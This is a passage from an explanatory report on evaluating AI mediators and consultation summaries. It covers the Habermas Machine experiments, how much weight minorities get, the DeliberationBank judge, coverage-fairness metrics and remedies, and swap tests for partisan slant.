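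These participants had no conversation either, so the result doesn't show that a mediator is better than an ordinary discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, groups decided how to divide money between charities. The average consensus score rose from 51.8 to 80.7 in groups without an AI facilitator, and from 51.1 to 77.5 in one of the facilitated conditions. Groups can therefore move much closer to consensus without AI, although people who have to settle on an allocation have a stronger reason to converge than people who rate statements about Brexit.

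Tentative evidence also suggests that the procedure matters more than who mediates. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They suggest that it may come from the format, in which each person writes privately and a mediator proposes a common text. However, this was an exploratory analysis of selected rounds, and the participants had also read the machine's statement, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of the format from that of the machine's statement.

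### How much weight the minority got

In 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments, group members began on both sides of the question. The minority, meaning those whose own rating put them on the less popular side, made up 29% of a group on average. A proportionate statement would presumably give their opinions about 29% of the weight.

The researchers used embeddings to measure the weight. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers (768 here), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the researchers embedded one sentence in favour and one against and drew a line between them. They then calculated where each opinion and each group statement fell along the line, and which mixture of majority and minority opinions would best reproduce the statement's position.

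The neighbours who disagree about closing their high street give a simplified example. On a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), suppose the three supporters' letters average 0.8 and the two opponents' letters average 0.2. A statement at 0.56 then corresponds to a mixture of 60% majority and 40% minority, the same proportions as in the group.

On this measure, first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, in line with its share of the group, and revised statements gave it 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. The positions of 96% of statements also fell between the most opposed opinions in the group.

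The measure has several weaknesses:

- It is a rough guide to what people think. The position of a participant's text on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with the rating they gave, so it explains 41% of the variation in ratings.
- It can mistake evasion for generosity. A statement about clean air and access that never mentions closing the street might land at 0.5. The method would then give the two opponents a weight of 0.5, more than their share, although the text says nothing about the question that divides the group.
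- The weights are averages. A system that ignored the minority in half of the groups and gave it double weight in the rest would get the same score.
- It records which side a text is on but not whose reasons it includes. A statement could have the right position and still leave out the man whose mother can't walk to the chemist.

The measure is also imperfect, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, because good common ground often contains ideas that appear in none of the original opinions. The outside raters provide a useful check. They saw no difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether the minority's view was present.

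The revised texts moved towards the minority, but participants' opinions moved towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, the minority should have gained more often, because the majority has more members to lose. The researchers found no relationship between the share of majority-favouring statements participants saw and how far their opinions moved, so the drift remains unexplained. Organisers can't assume that minority members will keep their position just because the text gives their views ample space.

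### The virtual assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the system on a sample closer to the British public, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and agreement within groups increased again.

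Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. The table shows the percentage of participants on the "agree" side.

| Position | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
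| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two positions and marginal for the other three. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine positions. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could have been due to chance.

Separate groups could have shifted in parallel because they responded to the same good arguments, as one would hope, or because the same model nudged them all in the same direction. Four of the five shifts are towards positions more common on the left, so the second explanation needs a test.

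Tessler and colleagues tested whether more members moved towards agreement in groups whose statements more often fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. The estimated slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.15), which they take as an argument against model bias as the cause of the movement.

It is a weak one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as the estimate. A lean that affected every group's statements on a question equally would be hard to detect by comparing those groups. The test also reuses the position measure, which can't capture a tilt in the reasons or examples a statement includes. A stronger design would have had other groups discuss the same nine questions with a human mediator or with none, to see whether opinions shifted in the same directions.

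The event also lacked much of what makes a citizens' assembly: members had three hours in total, with no expert testimony and no phase for establishing facts. The Habermas Machine doesn't check claims, so if a group's opinions rest on a false belief about asylum law, its statement may too. High endorsement in these conditions shows that people accept the text given what they already believe, but they might reject it after hearing from an expert.

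### Amateurs, bonuses and vague wording

A professional mediator would normally ask questions, notice what someone is reluctant to say and try out proposals before writing anything down. The mediators in this experiment could only turn five short paragraphs into one, in a single attempt, which is a task that suits a language model well. The machine also picked each statement from 16 drafts, while each human submitted one text. The comparison therefore shows that the whole system beats a briefed amateur at one-shot drafting, but not how much of the difference comes from better writing and how much from having 16 attempts.

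The researchers had trained the machine to maximise endorsement, but the result isn't circular, because new participants judged the statements and the human mediators had a financial reason to seek endorsement too. But an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the study didn't track how participants' attitudes to one another changed. The study therefore can't show whether they came to respect their opponents or merely accepted the wording.

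Vagueness is the cheapest way to win endorsement, because everyone can read their own view into a loose sentence. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether this happened, using the public data from the experiments. (One of them, Michiel Bakker, also co-led the original study.) Their idea is to measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text implies in concrete cases. If a share x of raters think that a statement permits a given case, the score for that case is

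4x(1 − x)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases.

For example, raters might judge whether the high street statement that any change "must let shops receive deliveries" permits a ban on vans between eleven and four. The score is 1 if half of them think it does, and 0.36 if nine in ten do.

Dong and colleagues scored about 70 of the machine's statements on each of eight topics for ambiguity. The more ambiguous statements got markedly fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of participants who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. In four Polis conversations, ambiguous comments were also no better than clearer ones at attracting support from both camps.

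This makes it less likely that the machine's statements were rated highly because they were vague, but the evidence is indirect. The ratings came from a language model playing stakeholders with different backgrounds. In the one check against real people, on 20 university speech policies, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.48. The study is correlational and doesn't control for length. It also compares the machine's statements only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they were vaguer than the human mediators' statements.

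### Do people trust the text because a machine wrote it?

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg discussed the study in "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes", a letter published in *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a notice from the research group MINT Lab, they are concerned that participants may have judged the process partly by its apparent objectivity. People may trust the system because they misunderstand the choices that went into it, such as the ranking method or how its developers tuned the model. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how these perceptions affect the outcome.

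Their argument can't explain why groups preferred revisions that used their critiques, because the machine wrote both versions. It is a more serious problem for the finding on convergence. The mediated groups knew they were reading statements from an algorithm, while the comparison group knew they were reading people's opinions, so part of the difference could be deference to a source that seemed neutral. The similar convergence after human mediators' winning statements counts against this, though those participants had also seen the machine's text.

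Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that people respond to an AI label in different ways. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which people discussed such a belief with a chatbot labelled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label rated the chatbot as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Within that group, however, people who tended to believe that machines are objective rated it as more neutral and changed their minds more. Cohen and Kugelberg could therefore be right about some participants even if the label makes a chatbot seem less neutral on average. However, persuading an individual is a different task from drafting a text for a group.

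A researcher could settle the matter by showing groups the same statements with the human and machine labels swapped. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the 2026 follow-up essay, doesn't cite the letter. It discusses the opposite problem, that some people distrust algorithms even when the results are good, and recommends explaining clearly how the system works. This would also help with Cohen and Kugelberg's problem, since participants who know that developers chose the voting rule are less likely to mistake its output for a neutral fact.

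### Comparisons since 2024

Later studies have used newer models and people outside Britain, but on different tasks. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 Americans played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a customer played by GPT-4o. Each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator, and both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

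Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with the human mediator and 54% with no mediator. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's true failure rate could be anywhere from 30 points lower than the human's to 8 points higher, so the study neither shows that the AI produced more agreements nor rules out a large benefit.

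Hale and Gratch did find differences during the mediation. Sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI intervened, with the average score for negative emotion falling from 0.24 to 0.18, while human interventions made no significant difference. Another model assigned these scores, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators. The AI also suggested trade-offs, a central part of a mediator's job, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. The humans' suggestions were often just that both parties would have to compromise, whereas a trained mediator would presumably have gone further.

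Comparing AI with amateurs is a recurring weakness of this research. In *Robots in the Middle*, an earlier study of fifty hypothetical disputes, a model did better than people at choosing how to intervene and at wording the message. But none of those people was a professional mediator, as *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, an article from the legal technology organisation EDRM, points out. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in short conversations that prepared people for a dispute between roommates, but its 38 student participants were too few to detect anything but a large difference.

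Other researchers have rebuilt or varied the machine. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a version of the procedure that runs on a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. Statements were scored automatically on how predictable they were to a language model, where lower is better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate statement and 15.55 with fifty, so drafting more candidates didn't improve the result. A simpler method, which generates several statements and keeps the best-scoring one, did better throughout. This isn't a failed replication, because no people rated the texts and the original system had a reward model trained on human rankings. But it suggests that a team that copies the design without the training data can't expect the simulated election to help.

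*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) compared three models as facilitators of a live chat. ChatGPT 4.0 produced proposals closest in meaning to the participants' opinions and needed the fewest attempts to reach consensus. The study had no human facilitator for comparison.

None of these studies repeats the original experiment with a current model and professional mediators. The 56% figure still comes from British participants in 2023, an old model and amateur mediators. A new comparison should also control length more strictly by giving both writers the same word limit, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated longer statements more highly. In *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), which compared human and AI attempts to calm online arguments, the AI's texts were much longer and denser, contained fewer questions, and were harder to read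 by about two standard deviations on a standard readability score.

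## Measuring whether a summary represents each contributor

The five members of a mediated group can read a draft and say whether they would sign it, but most people who answer a public consultation never see the summary. An official who reads only the summary can't tell whose views are missing. Evaluators therefore score how fully the summary captures each person's response, then compare the scores across groups of respondents.

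### Why the average misleads

Suppose 100 residents write to the council about closing the high street to cars, with 85 in favour and 15 against. An evaluator scores two summaries against each letter, from 0 (the summary ignores it) to 1 (the summary captures it fully).

| | 85 supporters | 15 opponents | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Summary 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.711 | 0.06 |

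Summary 1 has the higher average score. Choosing summary 2 instead would lower each supporter's score by 0.08 and raise each opponent's by 0.36. Supporters outnumber opponents by almost six to one, so their combined loss is larger than the opponents' combined gain. The problem gets worse as the minority shrinks. If only 5 of the 100 residents opposed the closure, a summary could score 0.80 for every supporter and zero for every opponent and still average 0.76.

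The gap between groups can also mislead, because a summary with a low score of 0.30 for everyone has no gap. Evaluators should report each group's score alongside the average. They should also read the responses of the lowest-scoring contributors, who may share a trait that nobody had thought to group them by.

### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, released in October 2025 with a dataset called DeliberationBank, applies this procedure on a large scale. The researchers collected opinions on ten questions from 300 US residents per question, 3,000 in all. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how AI had changed the respondent's life.

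Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and the researchers recruited 4,500 new people to judge them, six for each summary. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how far it reflected their own perspective;
- informativeness;
- neutrality;
- policy approval, or whether they would want policymakers to use it.

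They also compared it with a second summary on the same dimensions.

The researchers used 80% of this data to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that predicts the four ratings from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. Finally, they had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion it was meant to cover.

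Averaged over the four dimensions, the scores ran from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. To fit ratings and comparisons on one scale, the researchers left room at both ends, converting a rating of 1 to 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75, so one point on the raters' scale is worth 0.125. The best model's score corresponds to a rating of almost exactly 4, which the raters' form called "slightly good", and the worst model's to 3.4. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of historical interest, but even then bigger models did not always produce better summaries. The full GPT-5 scored 0.617, slightly below GPT-5 Mini.

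Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. A more benign explanation is that the first hundred responses contain most of the common arguments and later ones mostly repeat them. The average score can't show which explanation is correct, because probably only a few people hold an argument that first appears in the 250th response, and leaving it out hardly affects the average.

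The prompt was for an overall summary of the comments and didn't mention minority views, so the results show what an official would get by default. A more careful prompt might give better results.

### Who counts as a minority

To test how well models represent minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. They counted those who said yes as the minority and grouped together those who said no or weren't sure.

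All the models scored lower on representativeness for the minority. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly two-thirds and one-sixth of a point on the five-point scale. The researchers suggest that the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people there described themselves as a minority, which made them easier to overlook. On tariffs, being in the minority could lower the representativeness score about as much as replacing the best of the 18 models with the worst, a difference of 0.07 in overall score.

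The researchers also defined a minority opinion as one whose content is rare among the responses. This definition requires no extra survey question, so evaluators can apply it to existing data. Across all ten questions, the gap between minority and other opinions was 0.036. When the researchers divided people at random instead, the two groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

The two definitions pick out largely different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One reason is that the survey question relies on people's guesses about what the rest of the country thinks, which can be wrong. Even those who guess correctly may express an unpopular position in very common words. For example, the shopkeeper on the high street may know that most residents want the closure, but her letter's content isn't rare if a dozen other traders sent the same letter about deliveries. Conversely, a supporter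 of the closure shares the majority view but may be the only person to mention noise. The Habermas Machine experiments used a third definition, the side each person took.

How an organiser should define a minority depends on the purpose of the summary. If the losing side might reject the decision, the organiser should check whether the summary represents people who oppose the popular option or feel outnumbered. Looking for contributions with rare content is better when the concern is that the council will miss a fact only one resident knows. A system can close the gap in representation for one of these groups but not the other, so the claim that a summary "represents minorities" is of little use unless the evaluator specifies which minority.

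Rare content is often first-hand experience, and some evidence suggests that models are especially likely to leave it out. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments on proposed US regulations written by people with comments written by language models. Procedural claims made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the people's, while claims from experience made up only 0.8% of the models' claims. The paper suggests that a model summarising 100,000 comments could give them a similarly legalistic reading. However, it tested models on writing comments, not summarising them. A model summarising comments is given people's first-hand accounts, so it may do better.

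### Can the judge detect a gap of a few hundredths?

All of these gaps depend on DeliberationJudge's scores, because no human rated the summaries on behalf of the minority contributors. Those scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48 on average, so they explain less than a quarter of the variation in those ratings. General-purpose models did worse. Without examples, none reached a correlation of 0.4 on any dimension, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. The difference was smaller on representativeness alone, where GPT-5 reached 0.42 after seeing five examples, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge.

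Some of the disagreement must come from the human raters. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so there is no way to tell how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. If human ratings are very noisy, even a perfect judge's ratings would have a correlation with them well below 1.

A judge whose scores correlate only weakly for individuals can still give accurate averages for groups. If it is as likely to score someone too high as too low, the errors cancel out over hundreds of people. The comparison with random groups produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, which shows that the errors largely cancel out. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.036.

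However, random groups can't reveal an error that affects minorities in particular. DeliberationJudge was trained on ratings in which unusual opinions were, by definition, scarce. It may miss an oddly expressed view that a summary does cover, and so report a gap where none exists. But uncertain predictions also tend to fall close to the average, which would make a real gap look smaller. The published correlations pool all the raters, so they don't show which error is more likely. The direction of the gap is fairly credible because it appeared for every model on both questions, but its size is uncertain.

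Small differences between models are even less reliable. On representativeness, DeliberationJudge's ranking of five models had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this well about one time in six. The margins of error in the published ranking, around ±0.004, account for variation in a model's summaries over three attempts, but not for the judge's errors. A lead of 0.01 is therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another.

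#### New questions

A council will usually ask a question that the judge wasn't trained on. The researchers tested the judge on two such questions, one on banning phones in schools and one on flexible working. Its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also did worse on the new questions after training on the same ratings, with its correlation for representativeness falling from 0.29 to 0.16.

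This weakens the case for a specially trained judge. Larger general-purpose models achieved correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 on representativeness for the original ten questions without any training on them, so they might match or beat DeliberationJudge on an unfamiliar question. Testing this would require comparing them on the same new questions. DeliberationJudge is much faster, taking about 0.03 seconds per judgment compared with more than 8 seconds for most general models. It would take 50 minutes to score a summary against 100,000 responses, while a general model judging them one by one would need nine days.

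#### Raters who weren't contributors

The 4,500 raters judged summaries of other people's opinions, so a low rating for representativeness is ambiguous. It could mean that the summary left out an opinion that was in the input, which is a fault, or that nobody in the input held the rater's opinion, in which case the summary was right not to mention it. The second case must have been common when a summary covered only ten people. DeliberationJudge learned from both kinds of rating, and the researchers then used it to score summaries for people whose opinions were in the input.

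An evaluator could instead ask contributors to rate how well the summary represents them. A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the evaluator would need roughly 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With a minority of 15%, this would require surveying about 1,200 randomly chosen contributors, or far fewer if the organisers invite extra members of the minority. Detecting a gap as large as the one on tariffs would take only about 40 people per group.

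#### The order of the responses

The same paper is inconsistent about whether the order of responses in the prompt matters. The abstract warns of bias from input order and the list of contributions includes it as a finding, but the test in the appendix found no effect. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeliberationBank, nevertheless cite the paper as evidence that models are sensitive to order.

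Evidence from news summaries also suggests that input order has no effect. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models the same articles in four different orders and found no significant difference in quality or fairness. Their inputs were under 5,000 words, but a large consultation can run to millions of words. Anyone with a long input can shuffle the responses, summarise them again and check whether the groups' scores change.

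### Proportional space or equal coverage

DeliberationJudge predicts how people would feel about a summary. Other measures are based directly on the text, with labels that show which side each contribution is on. These measures use different definitions of fairness.

Proportional representation gives each side space in proportion to its numbers, so the 15 opponents among the 100 residents would get 15% of the text. Another standard gives every side the same space, so the opponents would get half. Huang and colleagues measured both in their news summaries and found that models that did well on one tended to do worse on the other. Some conflict is unavoidable when the sides are unequal in size, because no text can give the opponents both 15% and 50%. An evaluator has to decide which standard applies before looking at the scores.

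Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that counting the space a summary gives each group works poorly when people repeat one another. Suppose the three supporters on the high street write only about cleaner air, while one opponent writes about deliveries and the other about his mother. A sensible summary has one sentence on each of these points, but it fails the proportional test because the supporters are three-fifths of the group and get one-third of the sentences. To pass, it would need to make the point about air three times.

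Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks how likely it is that a sentence of the summary reflects a given person's contribution. A separate model estimates this by checking whether the contribution implies the sentence. With K groups, the measure is

EC = (1/K) × Σ |p − pₖ|

where p is the average probability over all contributions and pₖ is the average for group k. Lower is fairer. In the high street summary, exactly one of the three sentences reflects each neighbour's letter. Both groups have a probability of one-third, so EC is 0 and the summary counts as perfectly fair.

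Equal Coverage seems the most suitable of the three standards for a consultation. A summary can state how many people are on each side, so it doesn't need to convey the numbers through the amount of text and can use the space for people's reasons. But Equal Coverage doesn't check whether the stated numbers are right, which needs a separate test.

There is little evidence that Equal Coverage matches human judgements of fairness. Li and colleagues took 25 summaries of product reviews on which Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed, and asked people whether each was fair. The answers matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. They report this difference as statistically significant, but a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.11.

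#### Errors that always fall on the same side

A system's summaries can each be unfair to one side and still be balanced overall, if different summaries favour different sides. Li and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, Coverage Parity, which averages the signed differences over many summaries. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the average shows only a consistent lean towards one side.

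They applied it to 13 models and found that most gave too much weight to negative product reviews. Coverage also depended on which group was larger. In sets where most of the reviews were negative, GPT-3.5 was less likely to cover the positive minority than the average review, by 0.067. Where most were positive, it covered the negative minority slightly more than average, by 0.019. Llama 2 70B covered the minority less than average in both cases, by 0.034 and 0.049 respectively. Being outnumbered is evidently not the only factor that affects coverage. Perhaps complaints stand out more than praise, which would make a summary more likely to cover a negative minority. The same measure can reveal a lean towards one political party if each contribution has a political label.

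#### Checking without labels

Comments on an open question are hard to label as for or against. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) avoids such labels by treating a summary as an elected committee. Each comment "votes" for the comments closest to it in meaning, as measured by embeddings, and the comments quoted in the summary are the committee. The researchers used a standard algorithm to pick ten of 75 comments from the Polis conversation in Bowling Green as a summary. They also sorted the comments by hand into six topics, such as transport and education, and found that the ten gave an unbalanced picture. The approach suits summaries made of quotations. To apply it to text written by a model, an evaluator would first have to decide which comments each sentence represents.

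### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to prompt the model to count the positive and negative reviews before it writes. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested prompts that ask for these counts and then for a balanced summary that reflects them. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people reason better about frequencies such as "15 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

They used sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets, some evenly balanced and some split 75 to 25. One of their measures is the mismatch between the balance of opinion in the summary and in the source, where lower is better. On product reviews, adding the counting instruction to a prompt that already told the model to think step by step had these effects:

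| Model | Without counting | With counting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.5 | 30.0 |

Telling models to count before summarising helped two of the five, made no real difference to GPT-4o and made the smallest model clearly worse. In one example Huang and colleagues examined, the smallest model skipped the counting and went straight to the summary. Results also varied by material. On political tweets, Llama 3 70B's score improved from 38.4 to 33.0 (lower is better). But the share of tweet summaries classed as unfair stayed near 66.7% under every prompt, which is also the share of sets with an uneven split.

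Giving the model the correct counts worked best. Huang and colleagues treat this as a theoretical limit because the true numbers are often unknown, but a consultation can collect them. A form with a tick box for "support" or "oppose" supplies them without extra work, and a system that sorts responses before summarising can count them as it sorts them.

Prompting a model for fairness can make its summaries worse in other ways. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) used a model judge to compare ordinary summaries with ones from a prompt that described the mix of opinions. On factual accuracy, the fairness prompt's summaries lost more often than they won, by 51 percentage points for Gemma 2, 24 for Llama 3.1 and 6 for Mistral. In the news summaries, Huang and colleagues found that prompts against bias reduced the share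 of people, places and organisations from the articles that the summary mentioned, in all three model families they tested. Telling a model to be balanced may therefore make its summaries more general, which would disadvantage contributors whose point depends on a specific detail.

#### Settling the balance before the model writes

A more thorough remedy is to take the decision about balance away from the model that writes the text. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. One model recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about aspects of the film such as the plot, script and pacing. An algorithm then looked for the combined set of verdicts that differed least from the critics' verdicts overall, and a language model put the result into words.

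Having an algorithm reconcile the reviews first helped weak models most. On a 1-to-10 scale for preserving disagreements between critics, a small Llama model scored 1.2 without this step and 6.4 with it. GPT-5 scored 6.7 without it, so a team with a strong model may gain little except an intermediate result that officials can inspect. GPT-4.1 gave the scores, and the only human check was the researchers' own reading of summaries for 50 films.

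If the algorithm adds up the disagreements and treats each issue separately, the rule of least disagreement will side with the majority every time. In the high street example, "close it" contradicts two neighbours and "keep it open" contradicts three. The merged verdict would be "close it", and the model writing the summary would receive no record of the two opponents. Anyone who adapts this method to a consultation should pass on the number of people on each side along with the merged verdict.

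#### Training the model to be fairer

Li and colleagues also tried changing the model itself. Their method, FairPO, generates three summaries for each set of documents. The first uses the full set. The other two each leave out a tenth of the documents, one from the side the first summary covered most and the other from the side it covered least. FairPO scores all three with Equal Coverage and trains the model to prefer the fairest to the least fair, giving more weight to examples that correct the model's current bias.

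Researchers tested FairPO on three small open models, using product reviews and tweets. The summaries' consistent lean, measured by Coverage Parity, fell by 62% to 73%. Quality held up, according to the same model judge that had given the fairness prompts lower marks. When people compared 30 pairs of summaries, they judged FairPO's fairer in 18 pairs and those from a standard training method fairer in 9.

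The imbalance within individual summaries fell much less, by 12% to 21%. A department that summarises hundreds of consultations a year would benefit from removing a lean that always favours the same side. Residents who respond to a single consultation would notice less difference, because most of the imbalance in its summary would remain.

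## Testing for partisan slant

A summary has a partisan slant if it leans further left or right than the contributions it summarises, so nobody can detect slant by reading the summary alone. If 70 of the 100 residents who write to the council about the high street usually vote for left-wing parties and the other 30 for right-wing ones, a summary that leans left may be accurate.

Partisan slant is also different from neglect of minorities. A system that neglects minorities will underrepresent right-wing residents in a mostly left-wing town and left-wing residents in a mostly right-wing one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found this kind of neglect in every model it tested. A slanted system would instead underrepresent the same party in both towns.

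Slant can take four forms:

- The text omits more of one side's points.
- The text includes both sides' points but words one side's less favourably.
- The system predicts one side's preferences less accurately, so a simulated vote miscounts them.
- Members of one side perceive a bias, whether or not the text contains one.

### The swap test

An evaluator can test whether a system omits more from one side by swapping the sides' proportions and running it again. For example, from 700 left-wing and 300 right-wing responses, she can draw random sets of 400, some with 280 from the left and 120 from the right, and others with the reverse. Human coders or a classifier then mark which side's view each sentence of the summaries expresses.

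The table shows how two imaginary systems might perform. Both give left-wing views 80% of the summary when the left is in the majority, as it is in the real consultation.

| | Left's share of the summary when it is 70% of the input | Left's share when it is 30% of the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 80% | 20% |
| System B | 80% | 40% |

System A adds ten points to whichever side is larger, while system B adds ten points to the left both times. Only system B is slanted, and testing on the real consultation alone would not have shown this. The slant is the left's share of the summary minus its share of the input, averaged over the two runs. System A's differences are +10 and −10, which average to zero. System B's are both +10, so its slant is ten points to the left.

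A system can pass without allocating space in proportion. One that always gives each side half the summary scores −20 and +20, which also average to zero. The council can therefore test for slant without first deciding how much space each side deserves.

A biased classifier will make a fair system look slanted, so the evaluator should first test it on the original responses, whose political side is already known. The two sides' responses may also differ in style as well as politics. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that models learn to summarise mainly from formal texts, such as news articles and government reports, and so may misread or overlook informal comments. If informal writers mostly support one party, the summaries will be slanted even if the system has no political bias. Repeating the test with responses matched for length and style would help to identify the cause.

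### Whose points get left out

Direct evidence from deliberation is very limited. No published study appears to have run a swap test on a real deliberation, or compared how left-wing and right-wing members rated an AI mediator's group statements. The Habermas Machine's own bias test can't rule out a lean that affected every group equally. The closest evidence comes from parliamentary debates, tweets and news.

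#### Parliamentary debates

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. For each speaker, a separate model read only the summary and reconstructed the person's position, arguments and proposals. The researchers compared this reconstruction with the original speech. Content missing from the reconstruction shows what the summary omitted, and content the speaker never expressed shows where the summary misrepresented them. Three human annotators checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

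Two Claude models covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because they omitted less of what those speakers said. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, showed the same pattern, but only when it summarised each speech separately before combining the results. A poor system can pass a test for slant because it covers every party poorly. When Phi-4 summarised a whole debate at once, it left out so many speakers from the middle of the debate that no difference between parties was detectable.

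Speaking order had a large effect on most of the models, unlike in the news summaries discussed earlier, and telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce it. This is another reason to shuffle the contributions, since one side may be underrepresented merely because its members appear in the middle.

The study by Cunningham and colleagues is the closest evidence to deliberation, but its party comparison adjusts for speaking order and not for language. Speakers of less widely used languages were also covered less fully, so if they were more common in some party groups, language could explain part of the difference between parties. The speakers were also politicians, whom the summaries should name. Most consultation summaries name nobody, so an evaluator would have to reconstruct each side's case instead of each person's.

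#### Tweets

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, used the swap design on political tweets. They gave nine models sets of 20 tweets that were evenly split, three-quarters left-wing or three-quarters right-wing, with 100 sets of each kind. The models were versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which are all older than ChatGPT, so the results are now history. For three of the models, the published scores convert into these shares:

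| Model | Left's share of the summary when it wrote 75% of the tweets | Right's share when it wrote 75% of the tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART Base | 63% | 52% |
| T5 Large | 63% | 48% |
| GPT-2 Large | 78% | 46% |

A system without slant would have the same figure in both columns. Across all nine models, the left-wing majority got 63% to 79% of the summary and the right-wing majority got 40% to 55%. Calculated as in the imaginary example, the slant was 5 to 16 points to the left, with no clear relationship to model size. GPT-2 Large had the largest slant, but a test that used only evenly split tweets would have missed it, because the model's summaries of those tweets were almost perfectly balanced.

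The classifier that labelled the sentences was about 92% accurate on tweets. If its errors were equally common in both directions, they would pull the figures towards an even split, so a true share of 75% would appear as about 71%. Such errors couldn't create a difference between the columns, but they could if the classifier mostly mislabelled right-wing sentences as left-wing.

Training the models further on summaries of tweets generally made the slant worse. After standard fine-tuning, BART Base gave the right-wing majority 29% of the summary, down from 52%. A department that fine-tunes a model on its past consultations should therefore repeat the swap test afterwards. Tweets are short opinions from members of the public, so they resemble consultation responses more than speeches or news articles do. But these models are old, so the size of their slant is no guide to that of current models.

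#### News, and whether larger models do better

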